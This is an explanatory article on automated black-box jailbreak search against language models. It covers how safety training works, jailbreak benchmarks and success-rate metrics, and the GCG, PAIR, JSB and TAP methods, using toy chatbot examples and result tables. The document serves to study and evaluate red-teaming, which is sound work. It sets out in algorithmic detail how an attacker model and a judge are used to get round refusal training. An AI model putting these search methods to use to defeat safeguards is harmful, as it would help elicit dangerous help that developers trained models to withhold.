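# Automated search for jailbreaks without access to a model's internals, and what it shows about the limits of safety training

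## Safety training, jailbreaks and black-box access

Automated jailbreaking is the use of a program to find inputs, or prompts, that make a language model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Since 2023, researchers have written programs that search for prompts that defeat this training. Many of these programs use only the model's replies, which any customer can see. Developers run similar programs against their own models before release.

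### How a model learns to refuse

The first stage of training teaches a model only to imitate text, so after that stage it may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Safety training is the part of later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The usual method dates from 2022. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers had people compare outputs of the model GPT-3 and used their preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues used the same technique in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) to make an assistant both useful and harmless, and updated it about weekly with new human judgments. *Constitutional AI* (2022) then replaced human labels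 for harmfulness with feedback from a model guided by a short list of written principles.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 in two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and the written safety policy, then produces reasoning and a reply. A second model removes the examples with unsafe replies. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the input, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A thorough answer that plainly breaks the policy scores 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is safe but gets a low reward, and a refusal that offers a permissible alternative gets a higher one.

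OpenAI's older safety training rewarded either full compliance or outright refusal, depending on the intent the prompt seemed to express. Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle. They show that an earlier model trained this way refused one prompt but fully answered another that asked for exactly the same information in different words. A jailbreak search looks for such differences between wordings.

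Other developers use other methods, and no standard approach seems to have emerged. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of intended values and behaviour. Anthropic also reported in May 2026 that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and that teaching a model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models. It looked for refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components of the network, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small targeted edits. None of the methods met all three criteria.

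Current models do well on plainly worded requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 still replied harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests made in a single message, while refusing few harmless requests.

### Jailbreaks and levels of access

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began removing the manufacturer's restrictions. For language models, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training".

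Suppose, as a harmless running example, that a publisher trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. If a reader asks for the murderer's name, the chatbot refuses. Any prompt that gets the chatbot to reveal the name is a jailbreak.

How someone can search for such a prompt depends on what they can see of the target, the model under test. With white-box access, they have the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and can compute anything the model computes. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model by downloading it. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read replies. Some commercial interfaces have also disclosed the probabilities of individual tokens, which researchers usually treat as a separate, intermediate level of access. Black-box access is the weakest level and by far the most common, since an ordinary account provides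 it. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Attacks* that a successful black-box attack shows that a company cannot protect a model merely by keeping its details secret.

A commercial product usually contains more than the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals as one layer of protection, alongside classifiers that monitor traffic and later detection of abuse. Someone whose request to the finished product is blocked may not be able to tell which layer blocked it. For this reason, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card run against the model with the production safeguards switched off. These tests measure safety training alone, so they understate the product's protection.

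### The search problem

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the task in one line:

find a prompt P such that Judge(P, R) = 1, where R is sampled from the target given P.

R is the target's reply. The judge is a model or rule that returns 1 if R counts as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Because the target samples its tokens randomly, the same P can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

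P may be any string. A prompt that drops the forbidden question and asks for a joke will also get a reply, so the judge has to compare the reply with the original request. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes the request in the formula as a second input to the judge. Deciding whether a reply fulfils a request is difficult, and reported results depend heavily on how a judge does it.

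The number of possible prompts is enormous. Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible strings of just 20 tokens. Knowing only whether each attempt succeeded gives hardly any indication of where to try next, so researchers put most of their ingenuity into getting more informative feedback.

Researchers report results as an attack success rate: the share of test requests for which a search finds at least one jailbreak within its query budget. A query is one prompt sent to the target, and the budget is the largest number of queries the search may spend on one request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

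ASR = (1/n) × (number of requests i for which some reply t ≤ K has Judge = 1),

with n requests and at most K replies for each. Take five requests about five detective novels and a budget of ten queries each. The search gets the first murderer's name on query 1, the second on query 4 and the third on query 9, and it fails on the other two. The attack success rate is 3/5, or 60%. With a budget of five queries it would have been 40%, and with a single query 20%. The search sent 1 + 4 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 34 prompts in all, of which three worked, so a rate per prompt would be about 9%. All of these figures describe the same run against the same chatbot.

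A success rate therefore means little without its budget. In the extreme case given by Nguyen and Menon's group, a method with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Some papers also average the number of queries over successful searches only, which in the example gives 14/3, or about 4.7, and leaves out the 20 queries spent on the two failures.

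Definitions also vary between groups. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate as the share of test prompts that work. If one of four prompts for a request works, the rate is 25% under this definition, but the request counts as a full success under the one above. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the model's successes instead of the attacker's. Given n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

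### What the test sets contain

The requests in these experiments mostly come from a few public collections. AdvBench is the oldest of the three in common use. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built it in two halves: 500 harmful strings that an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, which count as elicited if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. Nearly all later work uses the second half, which is repetitive. *LJ-Bench* (2026) notes more than 20 questions about bombs, some of them almost identical, so a method that solves one may be credited with several successes. Many researchers use a subset of 50 requests, chosen to remove duplicates, in which each request changes the success rate by two percentage points. AdvBench is still used in the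 October 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues and in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026).

HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours, of which 200 are self-contained requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The behaviours cover seven subject areas, from cybercrime to harassment. Mazeika and colleagues drew on the usage policies of four AI companies to write them, and added the contextual ones partly because a search engine can already answer many simpler requests. They set aside 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for testing, since tuning a method on the test questions would inflate its results.

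JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours, ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Eighteen come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 are new. Each harmful behaviour is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, to detect whether a model scores well by refusing everything that contains an alarming word.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, first unaltered and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The reworking raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, perhaps because they recognised the attack or failed to understand the reworked prompt. These percentages count single replies to prepared prompts, so they are not comparable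 with the success rates of a search that can try again after each refusal, which is an easier task.

### From hand-written jailbreaks to gradient search

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, trying different framings and sharing the successful ones on websites. Chao and Robey's group later tested ten of the most popular templates from one such site on seven models from 2023 and early 2024. The average success rate ranged from 0% to 56%, depending on the model. Writing templates takes time and imagination, and developers can train a model against a template once it is published.

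Automation had begun earlier, with a somewhat different aim. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to find a chatbot's failures before its users did. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for eliciting offensive replies, which raised the rate above 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the model had settled on one weak spot. Nearly every later method involves a similar trade-off between the success rate of its attacks and their variety.

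Perez and colleagues assumed no access to the target model's internals and required test questions in natural language, because they wanted to find failures that real users might encounter. Their program already had the parts of a black-box jailbreak search: a model that writes questions, a target that replies and a judge that scores the replies. But it looked for any bad reply to any question, whereas a jailbreak search has to get a model to answer a particular request that it was trained to refuse.

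Zou and colleagues solved that harder problem in 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which relies on white-box access. The method leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix of 20 tokens. It then adjusts the suffix to make the reply likely to open with a phrase of agreement, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually go on. Formally, it minimises

L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix).

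At each step, the program computes the gradient of L with respect to each suffix token, which estimates how much swapping in each vocabulary token would lower L. It keeps the 256 most promising substitutes at each of the 20 positions, for 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, computes L exactly for each and makes the swap that gives the lowest L. The standard run has 500 steps, so it evaluates L 256,000 times per request.

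The search needs the weights to compute both the gradient and L. Without the gradient, checking all single-token swaps would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 trials for one step. L depends on the probability of a fixed phrase that the model may never produce, and black-box replies don't include that probability.

GCG worked well on the open models of its day. On two models with seven billion parameters each, a single suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 98% and 84% of 100 new requests. This made it a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues also tested suffixes optimised on open models against five commercial models whose weights they did not have. Success rates ranged from about 2% to about 87%, even when they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. These models have long been superseded, but the spread shows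 that transferring a jailbreak from one model to another is unreliable. The search gets no feedback from the target model, and longer optimisation on the open models eventually made transfer worse.

The suffixes are also typically a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, because nothing in L favors readable text. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a filter can easily detect such text by measuring how improbable it is as language. Developers can also learn little from an unreadable suffix about what went wrong, whereas a readable prompt shows which framing the training failed to cover.

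These drawbacks explain the interest in programs that produce readable prompts using only the target's replies. The first prominent one, PAIR, has an attacker model (a language model that writes and rewrites the candidate prompts) revise a single prompt after each refusal, and TAP extends this to a branching tree of prompts. In tests by Chao and colleagues, PAIR's successful searches took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target, compared with 256,000 for GCG. This comparison slightly overstates PAIR's advantage, because it compares an average over successful searches with the total for a complete GCG run, and because each PAIR query also requires work by the attacker model and the judge. Even so, PAIR was limited to 90 queries per request, and GCG used more than 2,800 times as many.

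## Refining one prompt from the target's replies

Refinement means rewriting a prompt using the target's earlier replies and their scores. The standard example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Resampling, by contrast, means trying again without using those replies or scores, either by resending the same prompt or by having the attacker model write a new one. Transfer means taking a prompt that worked on one model and sending it unchanged to another.

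Refinement and resampling differ in what the attacker model reads before it writes. Call the request O, and call the prompt, reply and score of round k P_k, R_k and S_k. With resampling, the attacker model A draws every prompt from the same distribution:

P_k ~ A(O).

With refinement, it also reads everything that has happened so far:

P_k ~ A(O, P_1, R_1, S_1, …, P_(k−1), R_(k−1), S_(k−1)).

For k = 1 the two formulas are identical, because the target has not replied yet. A jailbreak found on the first prompt was therefore found without refinement, even if the program that found it is called a refinement method.

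### How a round of PAIR works

Before the search starts, the attacker model receives standing instructions that contain the request, the required output format and some examples. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of these instructions, each built around a different style of persuasion, and used them side by side. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of how to improve on its earlier prompts, followed by a new prompt.
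2. The target receives the prompt and replies.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply as 1 or 0.
4. If the score is 1, the search stops. If not, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

The target receives none of this history. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so a successful prompt works without the failed ones before it.

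With a yes-or-no judge, the score in step 4 gives the attacker model very little information, because the search stops at the first 1 and every score in the history is therefore 0. The only useful feedback is the wording of the target's replies. In some implementations, including the one Mehrotra and colleagues used, the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counts as success, so the score can separate a near miss from a clear failure.

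Suppose a grocer has trained a chatbot never to name the banana, and an attacker model is used to make it do so. The attacker model's first prompt is "Which long yellow fruit does the shop sell?" The chatbot declines to discuss that fruit, and the judge scores the reply 0. The attacker model attributes the refusal to the description alone, so its second prompt requests the recipe for a well-known ice cream sundae served in a long dish. The chatbot gives the recipe but writes "a fruit of your choice" instead of naming the banana. This reply also scores 0, but it is much more useful than the first because it shows that the chatbot will discuss things connected with the fruit and leaves out only the name. The third prompt is a geography question about which crop Ecuador is best known for exporting. The chatbot answers "bananas", and the judge scores the reply 1.

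Both revisions here depended on something in the previous reply. The evidence is mixed on whether real searches work this way.

### Many short streams

Chao and colleagues call one run of these rounds a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each for at most K rounds, so it sends at most N × K queries. N is the breadth of the search and K its depth. The standard setting is 30 streams of at most 3 rounds, which gives the limit of 90 queries. The streams do not share their histories, so an informative reply in one stream does not help the other 29.

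The group's experiments suggest that a single stream of 90 rounds would be a worse use of the same 90 queries, even though its last prompt could draw on 89 earlier attempts. In streams of up to 12 rounds, jailbreaks were most likely to appear on the first or second query, and further rounds helped less and less. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop.

Some of this decline would occur even if every round were equally effective. If each prompt had a 20% chance of success regardless of what came before, then out of 100 streams, 20 would succeed in the first round, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third, because fewer streams would still be running. Requests also differ in difficulty, and the easy ones drop out early. The many early successes mean that much of PAIR's success rate can't be credited to revision, but they don't prove that revision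 is useless.

The query counts suggest the same thing. PAIR's successful searches took an average of 10.0 queries against the open model Vicuna, 23.7 against GPT-4 and 23.5 against Gemini Pro. If the 30 streams advance together, the first 30 queries are all first drafts. Some searches will have run well past 30 queries, but a typical success seems to have come before the attacker model had read any replies.

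*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested depth more directly by running PAIR against Llama 2 for 15 rounds instead of 3. The extra 12 rounds produced two more jailbreaks, or 11% of all its successes. The paper's own method, with the same attacker model and target, found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. Much like GCG, it ranks prompts by how likely they make the target to begin its reply by agreeing, so it needs token probabilities that a black-box attacker lacks. Later rounds can evidently be productive when the feedback is fine-grained enough, which suggests that PAIR is limited at least partly by how little information it gets from the target.

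A comparison from October 2026 found even less benefit from extra rounds. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) gave PAIR 20 rounds on three small open models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with a method that rewrites the request once in a fixed style. PAIR scored 17%, 31% and 60%, and the single rewrite scored about 16%, 25% and 61%. They ran each attack once per request and relied on one uncalibrated judge, so the small differences mean little. Still, if the attacker were learning much from the replies, 20 rounds should have given PAIR a visible advantage on more than one model.

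*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) provides a counter-example from a neighbouring field, a search for screen elements that distract AI agents operating a computer. With a single line of refinement, success against one agent rose from 11% in the first round to 49% by the fifth. Running three attempts in parallel raised first-round success to 24%, but after five rounds the advantage had shrunk to less than two percentage points, so most of the gain came from additional rounds of refinement. One possible reason is that an attacker can learn more about how close an attack came from an agent's actions on a screen than from a refusal.

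The written assessment, the part of PAIR that looks most like learning, made a modest difference. When Chao and colleagues removed the instruction to write it, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. That drop is not much bigger than the gap between the 93% and the 88% they got in the main experiment with the same attacker model and target. Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions had a larger effect, lowering success to 76%. Those examples are in place before the first query, so they don't depend on the target's replies.

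Together, these results suggest that standard PAIR is close to repeated sampling from a well-instructed writer, with up to two rounds of revision. Its thirty streams also produce fewer than thirty independent ideas. They start from nearly the same instructions, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that the first drafts in different streams largely repeat each other and that many stray from the request.

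### When every refusal is the same

The process is hardest to call refinement when the target answers every failed prompt with the same sentence. After five rounds, the attacker model's history contains five prompts and five copies of one refusal, which show only that the prompts failed. If the target in the banana example had behaved this way, the second round would have returned the stock refusal instead of an incomplete recipe, and the third prompt would have been another guess.

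A record of failures still helps the attacker avoid repeating itself. Suppose it has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works. If it forgets its failures and picks at random each time, it needs ten tries on average. If it never repeats an idea, it needs an average of 5.5. If every reply also revealed which half of the remaining ideas contained the right one, the attacker could identify it after at most four replies. Without such replies, it could still do somewhat better than 5.5 by treating several failures of one kind as evidence against the whole kind, but it would have to draw that inference from its own prompts, with no help from the target.

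Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put this in terms of information theory. They measure how much a reply reveals about the thing the attacker wants to know, in bits, and call this quantity I. Their theorem states that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. For a 1% chance of failure the numerator is about 6.6, so replies that reveal half a bit each imply at least 14 queries, and replies that reveal a hundredth of a bit imply at least 665. The bound can't be right in this exact form. A reply that settles a yes-or-no question completely carries one bit, and one such reply is enough however small ε is. Its central claim, that the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/I, does not depend on that detail, and the experiments support it.

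Those experiments covered seven models and three tasks, one of which was jailbreaking. For methods that adapt to replies, including PAIR and GCG, halving the information per reply roughly doubled the number of queries needed. An attacker needed about a thousand queries when it saw only the answer, and a few dozen when it also saw the model's written reasoning. Blind paraphrasing, which ignores replies, needed far more queries, and the number hardly depended on the information per reply.

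This is the best evidence that reading replies helps, but it supports PAIR less strongly than it appears to. The adaptive group includes GCG, which works from gradients. The target models themselves wrote the blind paraphrases, whereas PAIR uses an attacker model with elaborate instructions, so part of the gap may reflect better-written prompts. A cleaner test would give PAIR's attacker model the same instructions and budget but hide the replies from it.

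Sabbaghi and colleagues observed that after a run of uninformative refusals, PAIR tends to drift from the original request to avoid being refused. In the fruit shop, the attacker model might start asking about lemons. The chatbot would answer, which would look like progress, but the judge would still return 0. The refusals don't indicate how to get closer to the banana, so changing the subject is the easiest way to avoid them.

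A developer could deprive the search of feedback by training the model to give terse, uniform refusals, but this would make the model less helpful and wouldn't protect against an attacker who tries many different first drafts. OpenAI deliberately moved away from such refusals when training GPT-5, by rewarding refusals that offer an alternative.

### Results on the models of 2023 and early 2024

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and each search was limited to the standard 90 queries. They set the targets' sampling temperature to 0, which makes replies nearly deterministic, so resending the same prompt would have gained almost nothing. They used Llama Guard, an open classifier, as the judge, mainly because it rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak. All seven targets have long been superseded, so the figures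 are of historical interest.

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average queries per success | GPT-4 jailbreaks that also worked here | Vicuna jailbreaks that also worked here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 88% | 10.0 | 71% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – | 27% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2% | 1% |
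| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

PAIR found jailbreaks for about half the requests or more on four models and for almost none on the other three. Chao's group attributes the low figures to those three models' more extensive safety training, but the models may still have jailbreaks that this search did not find within 90 queries. A successful search against Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents.

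Of the prompts that jailbroke GPT-4, which covered about 48 requests, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is roughly 31 requests, fewer than the 51 of 100 that succeeded when PAIR searched GPT-3.5 directly. Transfer failed almost completely on the three models that resisted direct search. The group suggests that readable prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses common to models trained on similar data. PAIR's Vicuna prompts did transfer better than GCG's to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, though not to GPT-3.5.

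Other researchers got different results with PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues tested it on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, and measured success rates of 94% on Vicuna, 81% on Gemini Pro and 0% on Llama 2. Sabbaghi and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker, 50 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's judge, and measured 34% on the same size of Llama 2. The reported success rates on that one model are therefore 0%, 4% and 34%. The requests, the judge and in one case the attacker model differed, and any of these could account for much of the spread.

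Researchers still use PAIR as a reference method. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) reported success rates of only 0% to 8.7% for PAIR on seven mostly newer models, but they did not give the methods they compared equal query budgets. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes PAIR as neither the weakest method available nor one of the strongest, and uses it for that reason.

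### Feedback that diagnoses the reply

If uninformative feedback is what limits refinement, a better judge should help, even though the target's replies stay the same. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built a search on this idea, called JSB. Its judge is Jev, an evaluation model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing out a verdict. In one call, Jev assesses four things about a reply:

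- its stance, in seven categories that include refusing, complying, doing both, and answering a harmless version of the question
- its relevance to the original request
- its specificity
- its completeness, meaning how much of the request it covers.

The search combines the first and third into a score between 0 and 1:

m = (P(complies) + P(both refuses and complies)) × specificity.

For the sundae recipe with the fruit left out, Jev might put a probability of 0.5 on "complies" and 0.1 on "both", and rate the specificity at 1/3. Then m = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The program converts this to a mark from 1 to 10 by rounding 1 + 9m to the nearest whole number, which gives 3. The flat refusal in the first round would have scored 1. PAIR's yes-or-no judge gave both replies a 0, whereas these marks show the attacker model that the second was closer. The attacker model also receives a sentence naming the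 main fault, such as "the reply engaged with the request but left out the essential detail".

JSB also uses the diagnosis to choose its next step. It runs six streams. When a reply engages with the request and beats the stream's previous best score, the stream keeps its approach and tries to improve specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise it switches to an approach it has not tried. A stream that has run out of approaches restarts from the best point reached by any of the six, so one stream can build on another's progress, which never happens in PAIR.

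With ten queries per request on 100 AdvBench requests, JSB's average success rate on five open models from 2023 and 2024 was 84.4%, compared with 58.8% for PAIR. On a second set of 100 requests, JSB averaged 95.2% and PAIR 78.8%. On three smaller commercial models, two of them from 2026, JSB averaged 54.3% and PAIR 21.0%. HarmBench's classifier, not Jev, gave the final verdicts, so JSB was not simply optimized for the judge that scored it.

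These differences measure success at a fixed budget and don't give a single figure for queries saved. The closest figure comes from a run in which JSB stopped as soon as its score reached 0.7. It used 8.9 queries on average and succeeded on 87.8% of requests. Extra queries added little on the older open models, where raising the budget from 10 to 40 lifted average success from 84.4% to 86.8%. They helped more on Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target, where success rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40.

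It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better refinement. Tan and colleagues ran PAIR in its usual form, with 30 streams of three rounds, and counted only the first ten queries. If the streams advanced together, all ten queries were first drafts, and the 58.8% is PAIR's success rate without refinement. On the same assumption, JSB's ten queries would have been six first drafts and four revisions. JSB's first drafts also start from deliberately different approaches, which avoids some of the repetition in PAIR's.

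The scoring rule also favors the method with the more accurate judge. When a search used up its ten queries, the researchers gave HarmBench's classifier only the reply that the method's own judge had ranked highest. A more accurate judge would therefore raise the success rate even if both methods had sent the same ten prompts. Tan's group varied the stopping threshold and the attacker model, but reported no run of JSB with only the diagnosis removed. The result is good evidence that JSB as a whole finds jailbreaks in fewer queries than standard PAIR, but only suggestive evidence that richer feedback is the reason.

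## Searching a tree of prompts by branching and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues designed TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) to reduce the repetition and drift they had found in PAIR's first drafts. TAP adds branching and pruning to PAIR's loop. Branching produces several different rewrites of the same prompt, and pruning discards candidates before or after they reach the target. Repeated branching produces a tree, with the request at the root, a prompt at each node below it, and the rewrites of a prompt as its children.

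Such trees grow too fast to explore in full. If every prompt has four rewrites, the tenth level contains 4^10 prompts, or about a million. Beam search, a standard remedy from computer science, scores the candidates at each level, keeps a fixed number of the best and expands only those. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP as beam search over prompts. The method takes little computation, but it never returns to a branch it has discarded.

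TAP also resembles Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 technique in which a language model writes several possible next steps in solving a problem, evaluates them and continues from the promising ones. Each node in TAP is a complete prompt that may already work, rather than a partial solution. Mehrotra's group notes that writing a jailbreak doesn't divide into intermediate steps, so TAP borrows only the branching and evaluation.

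### How TAP builds the tree

Three numbers set the size of the search: the branching factor b (rewrites per prompt), the width w (prompts kept at each level) and the depth d (the largest number of levels). Each level takes four steps:

1. **Branch.** For every prompt kept from the previous level, the attacker model reads the history that led to it and writes b rewrites.
2. **Drop off-topic rewrites.** The model that serves as judge compares each rewrite with the original request. The program deletes any that no longer ask for the same thing, so they never cost a query.
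3. **Query and score.** The target receives each remaining prompt in a new conversation, and the judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. **Keep the best w.** The program adds each prompt, reply and score to the history of its own branch. If more than w prompts remain, it keeps the w with the highest scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

Suppose the fruit shop's chatbot has refused a first prompt and the attacker model produces three rewrites. One asks for the sundae recipe, one asks which fruit a cartoon monkey eats, and one asks the price of lemons. The lemon question can't lead to the word "banana", so step 2 removes it. The chatbot gives the recipe without naming the fruit, which scores 3, and refuses the monkey question, which scores 1. With w = 1, every prompt at the next level is a rewrite of the sundae prompt.

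PAIR is TAP with b = 1 and without steps 2 and 4, which leaves a single chain of prompts. Standard PAIR runs 30 of these chains, so it starts from 30 first drafts, while TAP with b = 4 starts from at most four. The attacker model writes all of TAP's later prompts with at least one earlier exchange in its context, and these exchanges differ between branches. Mehrotra and colleagues think this is why TAP's prompts repeat each other less.

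### How many queries the tree needs

The standard setting is b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The first level has 4 prompts. All of them survive step 4, since there are fewer than ten, and they produce 16 prompts at the second level. Ten of those survive and produce 40, and each later level also has 40. The maximum is therefore

Σ b × min(b^i, w), for i = 0 to 9, which is 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340.

Actual searches used far fewer queries. The average against GPT-4-Turbo was 22.5, including failed searches, which the PAIR averages in JailbreakBench leave out. The average is low partly because some searches succeeded early, and the first two levels of the tree contain at most 20 queries.

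The off-topic filter explains much of the rest. TAP failed on 8 of 50 requests against GPT-4-Turbo, and the 50 searches together sent about 1,125 queries. Even if every successful search had needed only one query, the failed ones would have averaged about 135, well short of the maximum of 340. Against Llama 2, where 48 of the 50 searches failed, the same calculation gives at most 69 queries per failure, about a fifth of the maximum. The filter must have removed most of the rewrites, which fits the researchers' observation that most of the attacker model's prompts were off-topic.

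Pruning in step 2 saves queries to the target, but each deleted rewrite has already required one call to the attacker model and one to the judge. Even so, a search against a commercial model cost less than three dollars per request.

### Results against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP and PAIR with the same 50 AdvBench requests, attacker model and judge. They also graded the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. All the target models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results don't show how well either method works on current models.

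| Target | TAP: success (average queries) | PAIR: success (average queries) | TAP, graded by hand | PAIR, graded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.0) | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 60% (39.6) | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 44% (47.1) | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 78% (40.3) | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 24% (55.0) | 42% | 22% |

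TAP did better than PAIR on every target and used fewer queries on the three GPT models. But under human grading, its 40-point lead on GPT-4-Turbo shrinks to 18 points, partly because PAIR's score rises.

The two methods also had different query limits. PAIR's was evidently 60, because all of its searches against Llama 2 failed and they averaged exactly 60.0 queries. TAP could make up to 340. The difference matters most for Claude 3 Opus, where TAP averaged nearly twice PAIR's limit and some of its extra successes probably came from the additional queries. It matters less for GPT-4-Turbo, where TAP averaged less than half as many queries as PAIR.

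In another set of runs, Llama Guard checked every reply and replaced any it classed as unsafe with a refusal. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP's success rate fell only from 84% to 80%, while PAIR's fell from 44% to 22%. On Claude 3 Opus, however, PAIR's rate doubled from 24% to 48%, slightly above TAP's 44%. Blocking replies should not make jailbreaks easier to find, so these results probably vary considerably from run to run.

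Other groups found a smaller advantage for TAP. In the HarmBench experiments, Mazeika and colleagues measured success rates of 45.2% for TAP and 40.7% for PAIR, averaged across all the models they tested. On the version of GPT-4-Turbo that Mehrotra's group used, the rates were 36.4% and 33.0%, and on the Llama 2 and Claude models TAP had no consistent lead. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave each method 25 queries per request and had one independent judge grade every reply. TAP was the strongest of their four methods overall. Branching and pruning seem to help even when methods get the same number of queries, though by much less than the original comparison suggests.

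TAP's additional successes may include harder requests. The researchers sent GPT-4 the prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4-Turbo, and 18 of PAIR's 22 worked (82%), compared with 24 of TAP's 42 (57%). They suggest that PAIR mostly succeeds on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model.

### Which parts of TAP matter

To find out what each operation contributes, Mehrotra and colleagues removed or changed parts of TAP and ran the variants against GPT-4-Turbo.

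| Variant | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| With yes-or-no scores | 86% | 23.4 |
| With simpler attacker instructions, without detailed examples | 82% | 35.0 |

Removing the off-topic filter more than doubled the number of queries, because the target then receives every rewrite. It also lowered the success rate, even though sending more prompts should give the search more chances. This is because step 4 still keeps only ten prompts at each level, and off-topic prompts can now take some of those places.

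Suppose 24 of the 40 prompts at some level are off-topic and all 40 score 1. The program breaks the tie arbitrarily, so on average only four of the ten prompts it keeps still concern the request. If the judge gives a few points to a friendly answer about an off-topic subject such as lemons, all ten prompts it keeps can be about lemons, and the search loses every useful branch.

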